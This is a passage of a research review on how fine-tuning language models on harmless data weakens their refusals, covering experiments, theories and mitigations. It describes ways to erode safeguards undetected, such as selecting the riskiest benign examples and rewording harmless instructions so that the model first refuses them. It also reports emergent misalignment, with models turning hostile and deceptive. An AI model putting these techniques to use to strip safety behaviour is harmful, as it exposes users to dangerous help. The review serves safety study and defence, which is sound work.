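where the angle brackets denote the inner product. An example scores high if learning from it moves the weights more toward the harmful copy than toward the safe one. Dividing by the length of ΔW_m matters because short answers otherwise score too high, and without this step the ranking largely fell apart.

They again divided the examples into five groups of 1,000 and trained a model on each with LoRA. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after training on Dolly.

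| Model | Riskiest 1,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning on the same dataset can therefore be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on which thousand examples a developer uses. The rates fell steadily from riskiest to safest in 10 of 12 tests, which covered two datasets and two versions of the harmful direction.

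The riskiest examples may not really be harmless. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, in which a reward model rates the safety of each example from its text alone. The gap in unsafe answers between the riskiest and safest groups averaged 43.8 points with this method and 49.9 points with their own, though the reward model ordered the groups in between poorly. Because the text alone was enough to separate the extremes almost as well, some of the riskiest examples may simply contain questionable advice or crude language. Part of the damage could then be ordinary learning from slightly bad content, as with the general requests in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

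#### Answers the model would not have given

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from the data or from fine-tuning itself. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then trained it on its own answers. Afterward, it complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than before training, and far less often than when trained on the original answers. So the training procedure does little damage by itself, and most of the damage seems to come from answers that differ from what the model would have written.

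Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied one such difference, where the training data gives a helpful answer but the model would have refused. They took harmless instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca and reworded them to make the model more likely to refuse, but kept the original harmless answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.2% of the reworded instructions before training and 1.9% afterward. Llama Guard flagged none of the training examples.

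The model also refused fewer harmful requests. On AdvBench, where a judge scored answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), Llama averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples, 2.82 after the reworded ones and 4.64 after openly harmful data. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B scored in the same order, averaging 2.56 and 2.08 after the reworded examples.

Wang, Hu and colleagues isolated the cause more convincingly in a second experiment. They made four versions of the same 100 examples, with identical answers, that differed only in how strongly the wording provoked a refusal. Before training, Llama refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After training, the average harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Each version had only one training run, but the harm scores rose with the initial refusal rate, as expected.

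Training Llama on harmless instructions that it initially refused was not enough by itself to remove its safety behavior. In a preliminary test, the researchers added the same four alarming words to harmless instructions, either always at the end or scattered through the sentence. Llama initially refused over 90% of the instructions in both versions. After training, it failed to refuse 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench if the words had always come at the end, and 69% if they had been scattered. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place without changing how it treats requests in general.

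A company could perhaps create a similar mismatch by accident if its model refused too many innocent questions about medicines or computer security and it fine-tuned the model on helpful answers to them. Every example would be legitimate, but together they would teach the model to answer when it would have refused. This is an inference from artificially reworded instructions, and real customer questions might have a weaker effect.

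### Training choices that change the result

#### Learning rate, epochs and LoRA

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has the most consistent effect. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and found that raising the rate tenfold, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, weakened safety much more in all three models and on most tasks. The higher rate also usually improved task performance, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy has a good reason to choose the more dangerous setting. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), Guan, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on unusual harmless examples and found that harm rose to a plateau at rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

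Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches damaged safety more. When He, Xia and Henderson trained on the 100 mathematics problems most similar to harmful data, batches of 10 or 20 also weakened refusal considerably more than batches of 50.

Studies disagree on how the number of epochs affects safety. Qi and colleagues found that training longer didn't necessarily make a model less safe. In Fraser and colleagues' runs, the harm stayed level or grew with more epochs, while in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs it mostly faded after the second. The results may differ because Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained mainly on narrow tasks with checkable answers, but nobody has tested this directly.

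How far the training moves the model seems to matter more than whether it uses LoRA. LoRA looks protective at 100 examples in Guo and colleagues' table, but that run had only about 20 updates. At 5,000 examples there were nearly 800, and Llama's unsafe rate reached 44.8%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained on their groups for about 1,250 updates, and the riskiest examples raised the same model's unsafe rate to 79.8%, even with LoRA at a low rank. When they instead trained all the parameters of Qwen3 8B at a tenth of the learning rate, the model gave only 10.7% unsafe answers after training on the riskiest group.

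#### The chat template and system prompt

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, showed that prompt format can affect the result as much as the data does. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the GSM8K mathematics problems and tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 plainly worded harmful requests. With the ordinary chat template in both training and testing, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 2.75% to 11.0%. With a format that left out the special tokens, the rate rose from 11.75% to 40.1%.

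Lyu and colleagues tested a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to be safe. When they included it in both training and testing, the rate rose from 0% to 18.1%, so the final model was less safe than one trained and tested without it. When they added it only for testing, the rate was about 1%, and the model kept most of its gain in mathematics. Training seems to weaken refusal most when the prompt format matches the one used in training, which fits what Budathoki and colleagues later found in distillation.

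#### Model size and subject

Small models may be somewhat more fragile, but the evidence is thin. Excluding the unreliable single-letter answers, Llama 3.2 1B was the only one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' four models whose average harm rate rose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to identify the riskiest examples, which led to 55.1% unsafe answers in the 14-billion-parameter version and 28.9% in the 32-billion one. Larger models may resist better, or a ranking made for one model may simply suit models further from it in size less well. The reworded instructions harmed Llama 3.1 8B slightly more than Llama 3.2 3B, which counts against a simple rule about size.

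The topic of the data has no consistent effect either. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers on three benchmarks after Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained their models at the higher learning rate.

| Training task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 31.0 | 15.6 | 90.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.5 | 21.1 | 84.3 |
| Sentence completion | 21.4 | 20.5 | 75.6 |
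| Commonsense reasoning | 16.5 | 21.1 | 77.1 |
| Medical questions | 14.9 | 17.5 | 74.6 |
| Programming | 28.5 | 20.7 | 81.9 |
| English to Chinese translation | 14.0 | 16.9 | 67.5 |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics led to the most unsafe answers from Llama and Mistral but the fewest from Qwen. Translation was among the least harmful subjects for all three. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of subject. Before fine-tuning, Mistral already gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the DirectHarm4 prompts, compared with 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen. These starting rates come from one benchmark and the table averages three, so subtracting them from the table's figures doesn't show how much safety was lost. Several tasks also call for very short answers, and Llama Guard was again the judge, so the figures for those tasks may include some of the mislabeling that Vishnubhotla and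 colleagues found.

### When a narrow flaw spreads

Some narrow training data damages much more than refusal. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes the model as expressing hostility to humans, giving malicious life advice and acting deceptively. The bad teachers in Askin and colleagues' distillation experiments came from the same kind of training.

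Gulati and Raval looked for the effect in Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text. They trained it with LoRA on about 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then tested it with 150 text prompts and 250 general questions about unrelated images. They sampled three answers to each, had a judge model score them for misalignment from 0 to 100, and kept the worst score. At LoRA rank 128, the average was 70.7 on the image questions and 41.2 on the text prompts. At rank 8, the averages were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only test would have missed the problem almost completely.

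Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests underestimate the damage to models that accept images, and they are clearly right about this model. But the training examples were also questions about images, so the gap may reflect similarity to the training format, much as in Lyu and colleagues' template experiments, rather than a special weakness in handling images. They also report a score of 39.12 for a mixture with only 10% harmful data. Gulati and Raval give exactly the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error.

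The stereotyped answers were openly offensive and the code contained security flaws, so neither dataset was harmless. These experiments are a warning to developers whose data contains faults they haven't noticed, such as a company that trains a coding assistant on its own old and vulnerable software. They don't show that training on clean customer-service transcripts will produce a malicious model.

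### Does harmless data strip the safeguards?

For ordinary fine-tuning, "weaken" is usually a more accurate word for the effect on safety alignment than the stronger ones papers often use. Fraser and colleagues write that fine-tuning is known to remove a model's safety alignment, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues write that a small number of benign samples can erase it. On a narrow task with moderate settings, the typical change is a few points in either direction. General instructions, longer training or a high learning rate can add roughly 10 to 40 points. Rises of more than 50 points come mostly from examples selected for their risk or from settings that also damaged the model more generally, although Guo and colleagues' Qwen result at 100 examples is an exception.

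Fine-tuning can seriously weaken a model's safety even when one test shows only a small change. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on mathematics with the ordinary chat template, its attack success rate on AdvBench barely rose, from 0.19% to 0.26%. The rate rose by about 8 percentage points on DirectHarm4, which concentrates on categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail, and from 4% to 36.7% on requests with machine-generated text attached to defeat refusal. A developer who ran only AdvBench would have concluded that the model was as safe as before. Tests with plain requests show what ordinary users will encounter, but adversarial tests can reveal that refusal has weakened well before the model starts answering plain harmful requests.

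A drop in refusals can also overstate the harm. In one of Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, the model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests, but its average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5, so many of the answers must have been vague or of little use. Similarly, when Fraser and colleagues tested requests for hate speech, Llama complied more often after training on Dolly, but the toxicity of its answers changed little. Mistral's answers, however, became more toxic on average, and a few were extremely toxic.

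The highest figures are also poor evidence of how much safety behavior is lost by accident, because a developer is unlikely to pick the riskiest thousand examples in a dataset by chance, or to reword every instruction so that the model tends to refuse it. Such data is more relevant to companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models, since a filter for harmful text would miss much of it. Someone trying to remove the refusals from an open-weight model can do so far more thoroughly than any of these accidents would.

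## Theory and internal measurements of why refusal weakens

When a model is fine-tuned on harmless data, the training objective does not preserve its responses to harmful requests. This explains why refusal can change, but not why it usually weakens or why a few dozen updates can be enough to weaken it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none fits all the observations.

### What the loss leaves out

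Fine-tuning on a dataset D of prompts x and answers y minimizes the average over D of

−Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to token t of the answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Every probability in this sum depends on a prompt from D. If D contains no harmful prompts, the model's answer to a request for bomb-making instructions appears nowhere in the formula. Two models that do equally well on D have the same loss, even if one refuses such requests and the other grants them.

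Distillation on harmless prompts has the same gap. Even if the teacher refuses every harmful request, the student gets no direct training in refusing them, because the prompts include none. The teacher can still indirectly influence how the student responds to such requests if both started from the same weights.

Answers to harmful prompts still change, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If L is the loss and η the learning rate, one update changes the log-probability of a refusal r to a harmful prompt x̃ by about

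−η·∇L(θ)·∇log π_θ(r | x̃)

and nothing in the loss controls whether this is positive or negative.

A toy model shows why it might tend to be negative. Suppose the log-odds of answering a prompt are b − w·h, where b is a general readiness to answer, h is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and w is the weight on harmfulness. With b = 3 and w = 6, the model answers 95% of harmless prompts and 5% of harmful ones. Training on harmless prompts doesn't change w, because h is 0, but it can lower the loss by raising b. At b = 5, the model answers 99% of harmless prompts and 27% of harmful ones. Harmless datasets consist almost entirely of requests with helpful answers, so training on them raises b.

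In the toy model, training changes b in proportion to the chance of refusal. This fits Wang, Hu and colleagues' finding that harmless prompts do more damage when the model initially refuses them more often. The loss also explains why Fraser and colleagues found so little damage when they trained a model on its own answers. If the answers are random samples from the model, the average gradient is zero at the start of training.

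*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the term missing from the training loss. If a model starts out as safe as its developers wanted, the safety it loses during fine-tuning equals the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers, averaged over safety-relevant prompts. Adding this term to the training loss would preserve refusals, but computing it requires harmful prompts.

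The missing-term argument applies equally to chemistry and anything else the training data leave out, so a fuller explanation has to account for why refusal often weakens more than other abilities.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. In the extreme case, a model gives no probability to the first token h₁ of a harmful answer h, but would continue with certainty if that token were already there:

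π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x)·π(rest of h | x, h₁) = 0·1 = 0

Such a model looks perfectly safe, although safety training has changed nothing after the first token.

Real models come fairly close to this. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI's harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, its probabilities differed from the base model's far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. The attack success rate was 42.1% when the experimenters supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when they supplied forty. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

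If refusal depends on a handful of tokens, a few updates could undo it. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 openly harmful examples, the first tokens received the largest gradients, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. They also trained on harmless dialogue summaries, with and without a penalty that kept token probabilities close to their original values, mainly for the first five tokens. The attack success rate was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the summaries were almost equally good. This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter, because little else differed between the two runs.

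Shallow alignment does not fully explain why refusal weakens. Gemma 1.1 7B opened 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable", so its refusals were just as formulaic as Llama's. Yet fine-tuning on the same harmless data, without any penalty, raised its attack success rate only from 1.8% to between 2% and 3%. The theory also does not predict which harmless examples weaken refusal most.

Shallowness can also be avoided. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged preference training that, at positions 20 to 100, suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse even after the start of a harmful answer, and that version lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data.

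### A pull back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the weakening to the safety dataset being much smaller than the pretraining dataset. They treat a model as a compressor with limited capacity, in which larger datasets take priority. By their theorem, if there is k times as much pretraining data as safety data, adding a little new data changes the model's fit to the safety data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches more.

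The ratio can be enormous. For Olmo 3, k would be around 100,000 if each safety example in its instruction tuning had 500 tokens.

But the theorem describes a model trained on the old and new data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and uses neither the pretraining data nor the safety data, so the same ratio may not apply. The proof also assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

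Their experiments support elasticity only in part. In one, they saved checkpoints during instruction tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been more predictable, which would also lower the loss.

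In another experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but lost safety faster and ended up less safe. This surprising result fits elasticity well. However, unsafe examples directly train models not to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless data would have the same effect.

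Two other measurements fit elasticity poorly. Guo and colleagues' Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, although under elasticity such a small dataset should have almost no effect on knowledge from pretraining. And if fine-tuning undid safety training, the weights should move back along the path that safety training took. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked the weights of three models during fine-tuning on two harmless datasets. Movement toward a copy trained on harmful answers grew steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed close to zero or became slightly negative. They derived the safety direction by giving an already safe model more preference training, so it may differ from the path of the original safety training.

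### Updates that seem unrelated to safety

A model has billions of weights, but its refusals seem especially sensitive to changes along a small number of directions in weight space. If harmless training moved the weights in a random direction, it should hardly affect safety, because only about d/n of the update's squared length would fall within d sensitive directions out of n. For 1,000 sensitive directions in a model with a billion weights, that is one part in a million.

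Springer and colleagues argue that the estimate fails because training follows a curved path. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t·g + (t²/2)·Hg

Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. For small movements Δθ, the loss of safety is about ½·ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the answers to safety prompts respond to movement in each direction. If γ is the size of the sensitive part of Hg, weighted by F, the loss of safety is at least about

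½·(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

so doubling the length of training multiplies this lower bound by 16.

Springer and colleagues call the resulting damage inevitable, but their proof requires γ to be greater than zero, and they do not measure γ because the calculation takes too much compute for large models. The fourth-power law also applies only early in training. It could explain why safety sometimes holds for a while and then collapses, but their experiments don't test the timing.

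They instead tested whether a finished update overlaps with the sensitive directions. The overlap score worked best on data that a person could have recognized as bad by reading it. When all parameters of Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B were trained, overlap was high for openly harmful data and for bad medical and financial advice, and low for ordinary summaries and mathematics. The score did not clearly flag 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data, and with LoRA it did not clearly track harm.

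The trajectories that Wang, Zhang and colleagues recorded give more detail about when safety declines. During training on 5,000 Dolly examples, Qwen3 8B at first moved quickly toward the harmful copy, while its safety score, assigned by a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. This delayed collapse is equally compatible with the fourth-power law and with a simpler idea, a "safety basin" within which the weights can move without much loss of safety. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score declined more evenly during training on Alpaca, so the delay isn't universal.

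### Recognizing harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer convert that representation into a refusal. They call this conversion "routing".

Part of the evidence comes from a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its internal activity at earlier layers to show roughly which words score highest at each layer. In a Llama model trained on about 10,000 refusals, words that open a refusal scored highest near the final layer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the scores for those words still rose through the layers, but the scores for compliant openings rose earlier and higher.

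*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also finds that models hold information about harm that they don't act on. In its experiments, the tokens that open the assistant's turn were inserted into the middle of an answer. The model's internal activity at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content far better than its activity at the answer's own tokens, and the separation grew as the answer went on.

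Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position of the first answer token. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. That layer's activity almost completely determines the first token, so copying it was bound to restore the refusal wherever the change began. The result is therefore very weak evidence of where the damage lies, though Guo and colleagues take it as proof that the final layer causes the failure.

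Their measurements of the weights are more informative. They used the Fisher matrix to measure sharpness, which is how much the most disruptive change to a given block of weights would affect the answers. After 100 harmless examples, sharpness for refusals increased 11.2-fold in one block of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. If sharpness were the main cause, a training method designed to keep it low should prevent most of the damage. One such method lowered Qwen's unsafe rate after 100 examples from 63.6% to 32.7%, but Llama's only from 75.4% to 63.3%.

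As the routing explanation also predicts, refusal was very easy to repair. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy of Llama trained on about 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a copy trained on 256.

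Guo and colleagues conclude that the representations behind refusal survived fine-tuning. They may be right, but the ease of restoring refusals doesn't establish this. Starting answers with an apology also made the base version of Llama 2 safe, and that model had no safety training to preserve. Training on ten refusals could also have taught a general habit of refusing, which the knowledge tests they ran afterward wouldn't detect. A third of one model's answers were still unsafe after an apology, so some of the damage must extend beyond the opening words.

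### Ordinary forgetting

The simplest explanation is that training on new data weakens abilities that the data doesn't exercise. Refusal would then decline along with other unused abilities.

Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama and Qwen on science questions or news articles, then on the 100 Alpaca examples. After the Alpaca training, Llama lost 13.5 points on the science questions and 6.4 on the news, and Qwen lost 4.7 and 1.5. The same training raised the unsafe rate by 69 points for Llama and 56 for Qwen. This suggests that refusal is especially fragile, but the scales aren't really equivalent. A small shift in the odds of the first token can turn an entire answer from safe to unsafe, whereas forgetting one fact makes the model miss one question.

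Refusal and knowledge can decline separately, which is stronger evidence that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. In full fine-tuning of Llama, going from 100 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the model's MMLU score but slightly lowered its unsafe rate. With LoRA, the same increase made the model far less safe and lowered its MMLU score only a little. Forgetting probably contributes in long or aggressive runs, as Guo and colleagues accept, but it can't explain both patterns.

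### Measurements inside distilled students

Budathoki and colleagues looked for the same kind of damage in their distilled students. They averaged each model's internal activity over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the model's refusal direction. They used cosine similarity to compare each student's direction before and after distillation, where 1 means that the direction hasn't changed.

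Training without the chat template left the refusal direction almost unchanged, with a similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99. Training with the template lowered the similarity to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction also shrank, by about half in Gemma and 30% in Qwen, but by only 9% in Llama.

This matches the general pattern of unsafe answers and suggests that the template affects more than the wording of the output. *Any-Depth Alignment* indicates that information about harm is concentrated in the tokens that open the assistant's turn. If so, training with those tokens would disturb that information most.

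However, the harmless prompts in this measurement came from Dolly, which was also the training data. The direction would also change if the student had learned to process Dolly prompts differently but still processed harmful prompts exactly as before. Repeating the measurement with harmless prompts from another dataset would settle this.

The size of the internal change also doesn't closely match the loss of safety. Llama's direction moved least, but its unsafe rate on HarmBench rose most. Llama became less safe on that benchmark even without the template, when its direction hardly changed, though that result is probably an outlier.

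### Is there a separate place for safety?

Several of these explanations suggest that safety occupies a small region of the network, which developers could perhaps shield during fine-tuning. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters and found none.

Researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and identified the directions in which the weights had changed most. Harmful fine-tuning and mathematics training acted through these directions equally, whereas harmful fine-tuning should act through them more if they were specific to safety. Keeping only the part of an update along these directions preserved more of the new mathematical ability than keeping an equally large random part, but it also preserved more of the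 new harmfulness.

Removing the supposed safety directions from an update didn't help either. Training Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful data raised its average harm score from 1.47 to 1.99 out of 5 and its accuracy from 61% to 73%. The strongest filtering lowered the harm score to 1.49 but also lowered accuracy to 63%, removing almost everything the model had learned.

These results show that the directions most changed by safety training also matter for other learning, though they don't rule out a few directions to which refusal is especially sensitive. This casts some doubt on the theory of curved paths, which assumes that harmless updates start out almost entirely outside the sensitive directions. If mathematics and refusal depend on the same directions, ordinary training can damage refusal from the first step, and the curvature argument may be unnecessary.

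Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the internal activity produced by harmful and useful prompts sometimes overlapped more than the activity produced by two sets of harmful prompts. This is compatible with Budathoki and colleagues' refusal direction, because two sets of prompts can produce mostly overlapping activity and still differ consistently along one direction.

### Model size or safety training?

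Small models may be fragile because they are small or because they received less safety training, and comparisons of released models usually mix the two. Ji and colleagues separated the two by training Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on the same amounts of safe and then unsafe data. The larger models lost safety faster at first, the opposite of what we would expect if small size caused fragility. But larger models may simply learn more from each example, safe or unsafe.

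Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results for larger Qwen3 models suggest the opposite, but this may only mean that a risk ranking made for the 8B version suited the larger models less well.

There is somewhat better evidence that more safety training helps refusal survive fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained copies of Llama and Qwen on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals, and all of them started with an unsafe rate of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate was lower for the copies trained on more refusals, by 26 points for Llama and 5 points for Qwen. It was also lower after 100 Dolly examples and after 5,000 Alpaca examples. But with the larger refusal set, both models still gave mostly unsafe answers.

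Under the elasticity account, by contrast, the ratio of pretraining data to safety data should matter more than the number of parameters. Ji and colleagues found some support for this in TinyLlama, a small model with public checkpoints, which lost safety faster after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion. By that reasoning, a one-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens and few safety examples would be fragile, but so would a larger model with the same proportions.

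The available experiments therefore don't show that small size by itself makes refusal fragile. A proper test would give several sizes of one model family the same safety training, fine-tune them all on the same harmless task until they performed it equally well, and then compare their refusals.

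## Trials of methods for keeping safety behavior

If fine-tuning weakens refusal because the training data contain no harmful prompts, adding some should help. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on the three models and seven tasks described earlier, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the seven tasks and three benchmarks.

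| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by type of harm | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

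Random examples from Aegis made all three models safer, but random examples from BeaverTails made them much less safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy samples. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, and other researchers use the harmful ones to train models to stop refusing. A developer who adds a safety dataset without reading it may train the model to comply with harmful requests.

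DataRx, the proposed selection method, considers only refusals of harmful prompts. It compares the model's internal activity on each refusal with its activity on the answer it would currently give, and picks the examples where the two differ most, because the model learns little from a refusal it would have written anyway. Compared with the balanced refusals, DataRx roughly halves the unsafe rate for Llama and Qwen with BeaverTails but adds little benefit with Aegis. This is the fairest comparison because the balanced method also leaves out the harmful answers.

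Task accuracy mostly changed by less than 2 points, but in a test with mathematics data, the safer mixtures also generally refused more harmless XSTest prompts. Protection also varied with the task. Random Aegis examples lowered Mistral's unsafe rate from 90.3% to 27.9% when the task was school mathematics, but only from 81.9% to 80.7% when it was programming.

Including harmless prompts that look like attacks in safety training can reduce over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8B model trained only on safety data refused 32–36% of plain harmless prompts. When the training data also included an equal number of harmless prompts that look like attacks, the model refused 14–17% of plain harmless prompts, but its unsafe rate on WildJailbreak rose from 2–3% to 5–8%.

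### Screening the data and limiting drift

Developers can also remove risky examples instead of adding safe ones, as in the trials with o1-mini's boundary answers and the ranked Dolly examples. But a ranking that works for one model can fail for another, so screening doesn't replace testing the trained model.

A less drastic method keeps every example but changes how much each part of an answer counts in the loss. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found that citation strings made up 81% of the loss on a set of legal questions, while the answers the model was meant to learn made up 5%. Rebalancing the loss helped the model learn the answers. It also steadily changed how much the training eroded refusal, at the same task accuracy.

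A drift penalty instead charges the model for moving away from its original behavior. In its usual form, the loss for a prompt x with answer y is

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ·Σ_t KL(π₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t))

The first sum is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second adds up the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model π₀ and those of the model in training, π_θ, at each position in the answer. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. If λ is zero, this is plain fine-tuning, and if it is very high, the model can't learn the task. The developer has to keep a frozen copy of the original model running during training.

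The penalty, like the fine-tuning loss, applies only to the prompts in the training data. If those prompts are all harmless, it doesn't directly protect the model's answers to harmful ones.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, found no good setting for applying the same penalty on drift to every token when the training data contained harmful examples, because a weak penalty let refusal decay and a strong one blocked learning. They therefore penalized drift only on a small set of tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", that the safety-trained model favors more than its base version does. They tested this method on four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using training data that was up to 10% harmful. Attack success rates were 6–9% on StrongREJECT and 13.5–29.5% on HarmBench, and task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

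Their case for these tokens is weaker than they suggest. Raising the scores of 50 such tokens while Qwen2.5 7B wrote its answers cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. But banning all 50 raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could evidently refuse without them. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026), which tests a similar penalty, acknowledges that constraining tokens may not be enough by itself.

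Other versions differ in what they hold fixed or for how long. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the internal activity associated with refusal, and reports a large gain in safety and a modest loss of usefulness after training on harmless medical questions and general instructions. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty that fades during training to keep a student model from picking up its teacher's hidden traits while it learns the task.

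### Refusals in the student's own words

Safety examples often come from a larger model, and this can cost the student some of its ability to reason. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, explain why by splitting the change that safety training demands into two parts. Let p be the student's distribution over whole answers to a prompt, α the probability that such an answer passes a safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the answers that pass. If the student trains on safe answers with distribution r, then

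KL(r ‖ p) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the unavoidable penalty for answering safely. The second is the penalty for answering in a style other than the student's own, and it is zero only if the student trains on its own safe answers.

Suppose a fifth of the student's answers pass the filter, which makes the first term about 1.61. Suppose also that when the student refuses, it is brief 90% of the time and writes a long policy analysis 10% of the time, while the teacher does the reverse. The second term is then 0.8·ln 9 ≈ 1.76, so imitating the teacher more than doubles the required change. The student uses the same weights for mathematics, so a larger change is more likely to disturb its mathematical ability. The formula doesn't prove that it will, because, as Lee, Park and colleagues acknowledge, a small divergence doesn't guarantee good performance.

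#### ThinkSafe

ThinkSafe (January 2026) has the student write its own safety data. Each harmful prompt follows an instruction stating that the prompt is harmful and that the student should refuse. The student writes its reasoning and refusal, and Llama Guard discards anything unsafe. The student answers harmless prompts without the instruction. It then trains on the remaining answers with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told to.

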